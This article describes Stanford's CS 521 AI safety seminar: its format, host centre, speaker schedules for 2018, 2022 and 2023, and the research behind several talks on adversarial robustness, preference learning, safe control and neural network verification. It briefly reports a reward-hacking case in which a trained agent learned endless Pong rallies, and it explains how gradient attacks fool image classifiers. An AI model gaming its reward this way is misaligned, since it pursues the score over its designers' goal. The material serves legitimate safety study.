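# Stanford's CS 521 seminar on AI safety and its recorded talks

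## What the seminar is, who runs it and what records survive

CS 521, the Seminar on AI Safety, is a Stanford University course of talks by invited speakers. Each week of the spring quarter, from about the start of April to early June, a researcher, engineer or policy specialist speaks on some part of making artificial intelligence safe. Speakers have come from Stanford and other universities, from companies such as Lyft, DeepMind and Mobileye and, in one case, from the Supreme Court of California. Programmes survive for 2018, 2022 and 2023, and some of the talks are on YouTube.

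### Format and aims

Stanford University's *CS 521* (2018), the page for that year's students, gives the fullest account of how the course works. The instructor was Dorsa Sadigh, a computer scientist who works on robots and other autonomous systems that have to operate safely around people. The class met on Thursdays from 10:30 to noon. The page lists no problem sets, exam or project, but students had to attend to get credit.

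Students had to attend six of eight talks. The timetable listed ten sessions, but the first and last did not count towards attendance. The last was scheduled for 7 June, a day after the quarter officially ended. The final two talks, by Dawn Song of Berkeley and Norberto Andrade of Facebook, never took place. Song's was one of the eight, so students could choose their six from only seven.

According to Sadigh's description, the course examines "the challenges in the design of safe and verified AI-based systems" from the viewpoint of both industry and academia. The topics include safety, fairness, verification, reward misalignment and hacking, resistance to attack, diagnosis and repair, and policy and ethics. The last topic listed is the implications of AI safety for the automotive industry, the only industry named.

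The later programmes are similar. Stanford University's *Speaker Schedule (2022)* and *Speaker Schedule (2023)* each list ten weekly sessions, now on Wednesdays, with recommended reading for many of the talks. One speaker each year appeared by video link. Neither schedule includes an attendance rule, so the six-of-eight attendance requirement is certain only for 2018.

### Four terms

*Verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a given range. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Steve Eglash describes an example in *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). In an early prototype of collision-avoidance software for drones, a neural network (a program that gets its behaviour from training data instead of hand-written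 rules) advises the drone which way to turn. A team that included the Stanford professors Clark Barrett, David Dill and Mykel Kochenderfer wrote an algorithm called Reluplex to check the network. Reluplex restates the network as a set of arithmetic constraints and saves time by skipping combinations that can never occur.

The team tested two requirements. The first was that the network should advise a strong right turn if another drone approaches from the left. After an hour and a half of computing, the researchers had a proof that it always does. The second covered drones at different altitudes, where the software had already advised a weak left turn. After 11 hours, Reluplex found a counterexample, a situation in which the network gives the wrong advice. A counterexample is also useful because it shows engineers what to repair.

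*Robustness* is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are disturbed or unfamiliar. The two ideas overlap. For example, Reluplex can also measure the smallest deliberate disturbance that makes a network go wrong.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The "reward misalignment" in Sadigh's description is an alignment failure in which the score a system learns to maximise differs from the goal its designers had in mind. "Hacking" here means earning a high score by exploiting that difference. A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on an LLM.

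### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

The Stanford Center for AI Safety, a research centre in the School of Engineering, now lists the seminar among its courses. (The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is a separate non-profit.) The Stanford centre was almost certainly founded in 2018, though no founding announcement has come to light. A copy of Kochenderfer's Stanford profile on Coursalytics, *Mykel Kochenderfer*, lists the professor as co-director from that year, and Stanford University's article on the launch of HAI in March 2019 names the centre as one of the new institute's partners. It is unknown whether the centre existed in April 2018, when Sadigh's first speaker came to class.

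An undated membership document from the Stanford Center for AI Safety lists four professors: Barrett, Dill, Kochenderfer and Sadigh. It must date from between 2021 and 2024, because it lists Anthony Corso as the contact and Corso was executive director in those years, according to Corso's *Bio*. By February 2026 the centre had more than 16 affiliated faculty in seven departments and over 30 graduate students, according to its prospectus for companies, *Executive Overview* (2026). Barrett and Kochenderfer now direct it with Grace Gao, who works on navigation, and Kiana Jafari is executive director. The centre's *Our People* still lists Sadigh as an affiliate.

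A later membership document from the Stanford Center for AI Safety, also undated but with Duncan Eddy in Corso's place as executive director, divides the research into three topics: formal techniques such as verification, learning and control, and transparency. The 2026 overview has five:

- autonomous and safety-critical systems
- verification, validation and assurance
- the safety of foundation models, meaning LLMs and other generative systems
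- human–AI collaboration and oversight
- governance and policy

The Stanford Center for AI Safety's home page, *Advancing Safe & Trustworthy AI*, also lists five areas, but they are the three older topics plus governance and human–AI interaction. Language models have no separate heading. The headings are a loose guide to what the centre's members work on.

Companies pay to join the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Two undated membership documents set fees of $100,000 or $300,000 a year; the 2026 tiers cost $50,000, $150,000 and $300,000. Companies at the top tier work with faculty to define flagship research projects. The results of member-funded research are available to both members and the public, and the centre releases its software as open source. The centre names Torc Robotics and Accenture as core members in 2026, and lists other funders including the US defence research agency DARPA,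 the National Science Foundation, Ford, Siemens, IBM and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Members do not appear to have a say in who speaks at CS 521. The listed benefits let them nominate speakers only for the centre's online "fireside chats", a separate series. No company that supplied a speaker in 2018, 2022 or 2023 is a 2026 sponsor.

### Who taught it, and in which years

The 2018 page has Sadigh's own copyright line and doesn't mention the centre. The earliest known document linking the seminar to the centre is the February 2026 overview, which lists CS 521 under "Seminars & Special Topics" as a spring course, with "Faculty rotation" in place of an instructor's name. There was probably an informal link before then, since Sadigh was one of the centre's first four professors and five of the Stanford speakers from 2022 and 2023 (Carlos Guestrin, James Zou, Sanmi Koyejo, Emma Brunskill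 and Mac Schwager) are now affiliates.

Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 schedule names an instructor, so it is unclear who ran the course in those years. Stanford University's *Dorsa Sadigh* lists Sadigh's teaching back to the academic year 2022–23 and does not include CS 521. This is fair evidence that someone else ran the seminar in spring 2023, but the list does not cover spring 2022. Corso is a plausible candidate, having run the centre in both springs, though Corso's own account of those years does not mention teaching the seminar.

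There is no schedule for 2019 to 2021, and the only trace of a seminar in those years is a grant record. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar* (2020) records a $6,500 grant, made that January, for the travel costs of experts speaking at an AI safety seminar under Sadigh. This was very likely CS 521, though the record has no course number. It is less certain that the visitors ever travelled, because the COVID-19 pandemic closed campuses within about two months.

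No schedule has turned up for 2024, 2025 or 2026 either. The overview's entry for CS 521 shows that the centre still regarded the seminar as one of its courses in February 2026. The entry is weaker evidence that anyone taught it that spring, because parts of the overview were out of date. For example, it gives a meeting in September 2025 as the "next" annual gathering. The missing schedules are also weak evidence that the seminar didn't run, because the 2018 page is on a different website from the later schedules and pages for other years may have gone offline. The centre's older membership documents contain no course lists, so the seminar's absence from them isn't evidence either way.

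### Stanford's other safety courses

A student who wants a taught introduction would now start with CS 120, Introduction to AI Safety, which the 2026 overview lists Max Lamparth as teaching in the autumn. Stanford's page for the course, from when Barrett ran it, lists weekly readings and quizzes as requirements. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university programme on threats to civilisation, has a course with the same title, numbered STS 10.

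Most of the other courses on the overview's list are about robots and other moving machines. They include Validation of Safety-Critical Systems (Sydney Katz), Decision Making under Uncertainty (Kochenderfer), Navigation for Autonomous Systems (Gao), Safe and Interactive Robotics (Sadigh), two courses on robot autonomy, and two on control and state estimation. Guestrin teaches the ethics of AI, Koyejo teaches the general introduction to AI, and the psychiatrist Nina Vasan teaches a course on AI and mental health.

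By October 2026, the Stanford Center for AI Safety had added Governing Artificial Intelligence, led by Nate Persily, Rob Reich, Anka Reuel and Koyejo, to its course page. The course already existed in September 2025, when *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) set out a syllabus for students of law, computer science, communication and political science. The October page does not list CS 521 among its current or advanced courses, so the February overview is the latest document to include it.

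### Recordings

Stanford Online, the university's online-teaching arm, publishes talks on YouTube under the label "Stanford Seminar". It uses that label for several series, so identifying a video as a CS 521 talk requires matching both its speaker and its title to a CS 521 schedule.

Some talks could easily be mistaken for part of the seminar. The 2018 course page lists Sanjit Seshia's "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence", but only as a recommended talk hosted by another Stanford programme, SystemX. Coursalytics lists a video of Kochenderfer on "AI and Safety-Critical Systems", a topic that fits the seminar, but he is on none of the seminar's three programmes.

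Two recordings pass the test, Anna Bethke's and Tatsu Hashimoto's, both from 2022. The table lists every talk on the three schedules except the two cancelled ones, so readers can check other videos against it. A dash means no recording has been confirmed. Brunskill's 2023 session has no title on the schedule, so readers can't match a video to it by title.

| Date | Speaker | Title | Where to watch |
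|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2018 | A director of engineering at Lyft | AI and Safety Challenges to Deploying Autonomous Vehicles at Scale | – |
| 12 April 2018 | Harini Kannan | Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety | – |
| 19 April 2018 | Florian Tramèr | Integrity and Confidentiality for Machine Learning | – |
| 26 April 2018 | Ken Shotts | Ethics, Public Policy, and Autonomous Vehicles | – |
| 3 May 2018 | Paul Christiano | Learning Rewards for Deep RL | – |
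| 10 May 2018 | James Kapinski | Verification of Learning-Enabled, Cyber-Physical Systems | – |
| 17 May 2018 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | The Near Impossibility of Regulating Artificial General Intelligence Development (and How to Change That) | – |
| 24 May 2018 | Claire Tomlin | Safe Learning in Robotics | – |
| 30 March 2022 | Anna Bethke | The FATE of AI Ethics | YouTube (Stanford Online) |
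| 6 April 2022 | Jerry Lopez | Challenges in AI Safety – A Perspective from an Autonomous Driving Company | – |
| 13 April 2022 | Tom Lue | AI policy and Governance | – |
| 20 April 2022 | Tatsu Hashimoto | Emerging risks and opportunities from large language models | YouTube (Stanford Online) |
| 27 April 2022 | Hadas Kress-Gazit | Safety (and Liveness!) of Robot Behaviors | – |
| 4 May 2022 | Zico Kolter | Recent progress in verifying neural networks | – |
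| 11 May 2022 | Carlos Guestrin | How can you trust machine learning? | – |
| 18 May 2022 | Jacob Steinhardt | Forecasting and Aligning AI | – |
| 25 May 2022 | James Zou | Lessons from evaluating and debugging healthcare AI in deployment | – |
| 1 June 2022 | Katherine Driggs-Campbell | Fantastic Failures and Where to Find Them: Considering Safety as a Function of Structure | – |
| 5 April 2023 | Sylvia Herbert | Guaranteeing safe control | – |
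| 12 April 2023 | Sam Bowman | What's the deal with AI safety? Motivations and open problems | – |
| 19 April 2023 | Dewey Murdick | A few lessons for "AI Development Teams" from a policy analysis shop | – |
| 26 April 2023 | Nigam Shah | Beyond the model: Considerations in Responsible AI in Healthcare | – |
| 3 May 2023 | Shai Shalev-Shwartz | On Responsibility-Sensitive-Safety and the ethics of building safe self-driving cars | – |
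| 10 May 2023 | Sanmi Koyejo | Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage? | – |
| 17 May 2023 | Aylin Caliskan | Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics | – |
| 24 May 2023 | Emma Brunskill | No title on the schedule | – |
| 31 May 2023 | Mac Schwager | Safe Robot Planning with Neural Environment Representations | – |
| 7 June 2023 | Chuchu Fan | Neural certificates in large-scale autonomy design | – |

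## The 2018 series: self-driving cars, misled image classifiers and learning from human judgement

Five of the eight speakers in 2018 worked outside universities: three at companies, one at the research laboratory OpenAI and one as a judge.

| Date | Speaker | Affiliation in 2018 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April | A director of engineering | Lyft | Building self-driving cars safely |
| 12 April | Harini Kannan | Google Brain | Adversarial examples |
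| 19 April | Florian Tramèr | Stanford | Trust and privacy in cloud services |
| 26 April | Ken Shotts | Stanford business school | Ethics and policy of self-driving cars |
| 3 May | Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Learning goals from people |
| 10 May | James Kapinski | Toyota | Checking systems with learned parts |
| 17 May | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Supreme Court of California | Regulating general AI |
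| 24 May | Claire Tomlin | Berkeley | Robots that learn safely |
| 31 May | Dawn Song | Berkeley | Cancelled |
| 7 June | Norberto Andrade | Facebook | Cancelled |

No recordings of the talks have been confirmed, so the abstracts on Stanford University's course page are the best record of what the speakers planned to cover. Published papers provide the technical detail for the talks by Kannan, Christiano and Tomlin.

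Two of the talks were directly about self-driving cars. The Lyft director led the autonomy team in the company's self-driving project and had previously worked in online advertising and at a hedge fund. The abstract lists three difficulties: moving fast while staying safe, using deep learning safely, and building in enough redundancy. Shotts, a political economist, asked whether the government, the manufacturer or the buyer should decide how much a car prioritizes its passengers' safety over other people's. Shotts also asked where companies such as GM, Tesla and Uber would want the same regulations and where they would differ.

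Tramèr, then a doctoral student, spoke about trust in cloud services that run models on customers' data. A customer can't easily tell whether the provider ran the right model, and the provider sees all the data. The lecture covered several remedies, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that a computation was correct without revealing anything else, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person.

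### Adversarial examples and logit pairing

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. In the abstract, Kannan promised an overview of attacks and defences, followed by a new defence called adversarial logit pairing, "the current state of the art defense on ImageNet". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers.

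The paper behind the talk, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), assumes an attacker who knows everything about the network and can change every pixel of a photograph, but only by up to 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random set of pixel changes within that limit. It then works out which small change to each pixel would make the wrong answer more likely, makes those changes, and repeats.

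The standard defence was adversarial training, which means attacking the network with altered images during training and teaching it their correct labels. This teaches the network that a photograph of a cat and its altered copy are both cats, but not that the copy resembles the original more than it resembles a photograph of any other cat.

Logit pairing supplies the missing information. *Logits* are the raw scores, one per category, that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. The method adds a penalty whenever a clean image and its altered copy get different logits:

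total loss = J + λ × (1/m) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ))

J is the ordinary loss from adversarial training, f(xᵢ) is the logits of a clean image, f(x̃ᵢ) is the logits of its altered copy, and m is the number of pairs. L measures how far apart the two sets of logits are, and λ sets how much that distance matters. Suppose a clean photograph of a cat has logits of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the altered copy has 3 and 2. The network classifies both correctly, but if L is the squared distance, the pair still adds a penalty of 2² + 1² = 5 before weighting by λ.

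With ordinary training, a network classified only 0.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly under attack. Accuracy was 1.5% with the best earlier defence and 3.9% with the team's own adversarial training. Logit pairing reportedly raised it to 27.9%, with 72% accuracy on unaltered photographs. The attacks were *targeted*, meaning that the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, and ran for at most ten steps.

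Kannan and colleagues also used their network to attack an earlier defence by Tramèr, who spoke at the seminar a week after Kannan. The defence's accuracy dropped from 66.6% to 47.1% in a setting where the attacker knows nothing about the network under attack. They warned that they had not proved their own network robust and that someone might develop attacks against it.

Within four months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the same kind of attack for longer on the ImageNet network that Kannan's team had released. Going from 20 steps to 100 cut accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%.

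Logit pairing had mostly made adversarial examples slower to find. Engstrom and colleagues plotted how the network's loss changed as they altered an image, and the resulting surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's. An attack that follows the slope needs more steps on such a surface, but it still succeeds.

Kannan's team accepted the finding but said the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the released network had also learned its labels from clean images only, whereas Kannan's team mainly recommended a mixture of clean and altered ones. Mosbach's team therefore trained versions with altered images too, on smaller datasets.

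On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, full adversarial training gave 16.3% accuracy against their strongest attack. Adding logit pairing raised this to 16.5% but cut accuracy on clean images from 41.2% to 37.0%. With a half-and-half mixture, the gain was larger, from 9.4% to 13.5%. Logit pairing may therefore help a little, but neither re-evaluation supports a sevenfold improvement on ImageNet. Logit squeezing, a variant from Kannan's paper that needs less computation, did much worse. Its accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 70.6% to 5.0% when the attack used more and larger steps and 10,000 random starting points.

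### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers are more robust now, but the problem remains unsolved. Bunzel (2026) reviewed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, in *VanillaBench*. The best ImageNet model classifies 62.12% of photographs correctly under attack and 78.80% without one. The attacker may change each pixel by only 4 steps out of 255, a quarter of the 2018 limit, so the 62% is not directly comparable with Kannan's 27.9%. Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean photographs, where the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison scores 91%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, which suggests that progress, or at least interest in the leaderboard, has slowed.

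A high robustness score doesn't mean that a network classifies pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each given different labels by two robust classifiers. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in the experiment matched people's choices about half the time.

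That result is weak evidence against the four classifiers. When two classifiers disagree, exactly one of them matches any given person, so the four were bound to average about 50%. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. They altered random noise until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For small images with 3,072 colour values each, the number was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single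 category. The network's "cat" region thus extends in almost every direction in the space of possible images, and a photograph of a dog is never far from it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions extended in fewer directions were harder to attack, but this correlation does not prove that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust.

Tramèr is now among the pessimists. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, describes even the small-perturbation problem as largely unsolved and argues that language models have made matters worse. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label within the limit on pixel changes, but for chatbots there is no formal definition of a "harmful" answer and no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Automated search is good at finding attacks on image classifiers, but it was still worse than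 human experts at finding attacks on language models.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

Christiano's talk was about the "reward misalignment" mentioned in the course description. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to get as much numerical reward as it can, so somebody has to decide what earns reward. Christiano warns in the abstract that better reinforcement learning could make people extremely good at pursuing simple short-term objectives, such as profit or user engagement, without making them any better at working out what they actually want. As remedies, Christiano planned to discuss learning efficiently when each reward depends on a costly human evaluation, and using AI to improve the evaluations.

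The abstract doesn't cite a paper, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced a method of the first kind. A person watches two one- to two-second clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Meanwhile, the system is trained using the reward model's predictions as its reward, and its new behaviour supplies clips for the next comparisons.

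To predict a choice, the reward model gives each moment of a clip a reward and adds these up. If the sums for the two clips are R₁ and R₂, then

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With sums of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the sums matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. If the person picks clip 2 instead, training adjusts the reward model to make that choice more likely. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since even a very easy comparison sometimes gets a careless answer.

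The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the system. With 700 human comparisons, the system did nearly as well on most of eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The system beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so each task needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

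The team then taught behaviours for which nobody had written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. This is impressive, though the researchers gave the feedback themselves. On the earlier tasks, each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

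One experiment produced reward hacking. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Collecting feedback throughout training mostly avoids this, because people see the strange behaviour and rate it lower.

That safeguard depends on people being able to judge what they see. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the system did badly at Q*bert because short clips of the game are confusing. The tasks in the 2018 abstract, such as making good policy and predicting long-term consequences, are far harder to judge, and AI might improve on human evaluation there. Christiano helped develop two proposals that year, though the abstract names neither. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and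 a person decides who won. In *amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to AI assistants. Both depend on a person being able to judge an argument, or a small piece of a problem, more reliably than the whole answer.

Learning from comparisons became a standard way to train language models, under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, and had people compare written answers instead of video clips. Later that year, Anthropic had an AI model make some of the comparisons by checking answers against written principles. But according to Rando and colleagues, the language models that researchers use to grade harmful output judge it less well than people do and may be open to attack.

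### Keeping a learning robot safe

Unlike a simulated robot, a real drone can't crash repeatedly while it learns. Tomlin's abstract describes a way to guarantee safety during learning by calculating *reachable sets*, the states a system can reach from a given starting point. A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as its position and speed.

The calculation starts from the states that engineers want to forbid, such as a collision, and works backwards to find every state from which reaching one of them is unavoidable. The remaining states are the *safe set*, from which the controller can still avoid every forbidden state.

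Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking, so at 10 m/s it needs 100 / 10 = 10 metres. At that speed, a car 12 metres from the wall is in the safe set. A car 8 metres away hasn't hit the wall yet, but it is already outside the safe set because no controller can stop it in time. At 20 m/s, the boundary of the safe set is 40 metres from the wall.

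The calculation uses game theory, treating wind or a slippery road as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. If a wet road could cut the braking to 4 m/s², the car at 10 m/s would need 12.5 metres to stop, and 12 metres would no longer be safe.

Once engineers know the safe set, they can let a learned controller do almost anything inside it. At 10 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the controller can speed the car up, slow it down or try new actions. When the gap shrinks to 10 metres, a safety controller takes over and brakes as hard as it can. A real system would step in slightly earlier, to allow for delays and measurement errors.

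Tomlin worked on this idea with Jaime Fisac and others in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview that Tomlin co-wrote, summarises the framework and its test on a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The safety controller steps in at the boundary and whenever new observations reduce confidence in the calculated guarantee, for example when the drone does not move as the model predicts. The quadrotor learned by trial and error without crashing and backed away safely when the researchers introduced a strong disturbance.

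The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Most systems have no simple formula like the one for stopping distance, so a computer has to work through a grid of possible states. With 100 values for each variable, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 grid points. A third variable makes it a million, and each further variable multiplies the total by 100. A full description of a drone typically has 12 variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation), which would mean 10²⁴ points.

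The quadrotor team avoided this by treating the drone as a single moving point. Strictly speaking, the guarantee then applies only to this simplified model, so it matters that the safety controller also reacts when confidence drops.

### Searching for failures and regulating general AI

Kapinski, who worked on verification at Toyota, presented a method that needs no such grid. *Falsification* means searching automatically for a situation in which a system breaks one of its requirements. For a self-driving car, the requirement might be to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. A program simulates a drive, measures how close the car came to breaking the rule, changes the traffic or the pedestrian's path to bring it closer, and tries again. Any failure it finds gives engineers a case to fix. Finding none proves little, as Kannan's team discovered when a longer search broke their defence. Kapinski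 therefore paired falsification with a method that can prove a system safe. It uses safety certificates, which are functions that show the system stays safe once a computer has checked them.

Cuéllar's subject was *artificial general intelligence*, AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Cuéllar argues in the abstract that society may have good reasons to regulate its development but would find this enormously difficult, and that any serious attempt has to start by understanding why. A regulator would need to detect the research and impose credible penalties. Cuéllar also planned to discuss writing a standard for several audiences and building parts of it into widely used technology. By 2026 the European Union could inspect general-purpose AI models and fine their developers, but its AI Act mostly covers models that companies put on the market, so the problem of detecting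 and controlling research remains largely unsolved.

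## The 2022 series: proofs about neural networks, forecasts of AI progress and AI in hospitals

Seven of the ten speakers in 2022 worked at universities, compared with three of the eight in 2018.

| Date | Speaker | Affiliation in 2022 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Anna Bethke | Salesforce | Ethics in AI development |
| 6 April | Jerry Lopez | Motional | Safety of self-driving cars |
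| 13 April | Tom Lue | DeepMind | AI policy |
| 20 April | Tatsu Hashimoto | Stanford | Risks of language models |
| 27 April | Hadas Kress-Gazit | Cornell | Robots with guaranteed behaviour |
| 4 May | Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | Verifying neural networks |
| 11 May | Carlos Guestrin | Stanford | Trust in machine learning |
| 18 May | Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley | Forecasting and alignment |
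| 25 May | James Zou | Stanford | Medical AI |
| 1 June | Katherine Driggs-Campbell | Illinois | Finding failures in robots and cars |

### Verifying a neural network

Kolter's talk was about verifying neural networks, which mostly means finding the worst possible output over a range of inputs. For an image classifier, the output is the score for the correct label minus the score for a wrong one. The range is every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. If the lowest possible difference in scores is above zero for every wrong label, the range contains no adversarial examples.

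The difficulty comes from the *ReLU*, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If engineers knew which ReLUs had positive inputs, the network would reduce to a linear formula whose minimum would be easy to find. But ten ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and one network in the 2021 verification competition had 14,436 ReLUs. In the abstract on Stanford's schedule, Kolter calls exact verification "a hard combinatorial problem" on which off-the-shelf solvers typically do badly.

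*Bound propagation* avoids listing the combinations. The verifier starts with the range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. Consider a network with two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose the requirement is that f(x) never falls below −0.5. The simplest kind of bound propagation works like this:

- x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x + 1) also lies between 0 and 2.
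- x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- From these ranges alone, the difference could be as low as 0 − 1 = −1.

The proof fails, although the requirement is true. The first term is 0 only when x = −1, and the second is 1 only when x = 1, so the two can't happen together. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of "stupid mistakes" of this kind.

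One remedy is to split the range at x = 0 and treat each half separately:

- For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x) is 0. The difference is at least 0.
- For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 1 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The difference is at least 1 − 1 = 0.

Both bounds are above −0.5, which completes the proof. On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting any case whose bound is too low until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. This is called *branch and bound*. For large networks, each split is usually between positive and negative inputs to one ReLU.

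Better bounds mean fewer splits. A method called CROWN uses straight lines instead of fixed ranges, which preserves some of the connection between the two terms. In the example, ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1, because x + 1 is never negative. ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. So

f(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0

and the proof needs no split at all. In larger networks the lines leave gaps, so the verifier still has to split. CROWN could not make full use of the information gained from a split, such as the fact that a certain ReLU's input is negative, and researchers had been passing each case to a slow linear-programming solver. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put that information into the bounds as extra parameters, which the program adjusts to make the bounds tighter. The calculation runs on graphics chips and was up to a thousand times faster than branch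 and bound with a linear-programming solver.

### The verification competition, from 2021 to 2026

Kolter's team combined these methods in a tool called α,β-CROWN and entered it in the 2021 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of similar cost, with a time limit for each question. A tool earns points for a proof or a counterexample and loses many more for a wrong answer. The best tool in each category gets a score of 100.

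*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that α,β-CROWN came first with 779.2 points out of 800. VeriNet, from Imperial College London, scored 701.2. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex from a team that included Stanford's Clark Barrett, came fifth with 335.3. The award certificate, *Alpha-Beta-CROWN* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), lists five category wins.

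Results in one of those categories show how much the newer methods added. The category's larger network classified 69.75% of small photographs correctly when an attack could change each pixel by up to 1 step out of 255. Plain CROWN could prove only 23.28% of the photographs safe, so nearly half had neither a successful attack nor a proof. The competition used this network and a smaller one, with a total of 72 photographs that had survived an attack. α,β-CROWN proved 58 of them safe, and VeriNet proved 48.

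The tool won again in 2026, scoring 2,344.0 out of 2,400 points in the main track, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Huan Zhang, a member of the 2021 team, now leads the work at the University of Illinois, and Kolter is no longer on the team list. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6 points.

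Some problems that were once hard are now routine. The competition includes the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex was built to check, each with 300 ReLUs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks, each within a time limit of just under two minutes, though faster hardware accounts for part of the gain.

Training methods have improved too. Kaulen trained a network that classifies 83.54% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it still classifies 66.04% of them correctly under any change of up to 2 steps per pixel. With changes of up to 8 steps, the best proven figure was 35.49%.

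### How large a network can be

The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements for it. Some of these allowed only one pixel to change, so the result doesn't mean the tool can prove every requirement for a network of this size.

The type of network matters as much as its size. The competition also had two small *transformers*, the type of network behind language models, adapted to classify images. They had only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of 200 requirements. The comparison with the larger network is a little unfair, because the transformers' set of requirements left out the easiest cases.

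A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, but the test is a poor check on that result. The test's designers had removed cases where an attack succeeded, and no tool found a counterexample in the rest, so a program that always answered "proved" would have got full marks. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

Transformers are difficult because of *attention*, the step that determines how much each word draws on the others. Attention multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, and bounding each one separately can give very loose results. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proved that finding the worst case for even one attention unit is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Ataei's bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than CROWN's on the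 attention units of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

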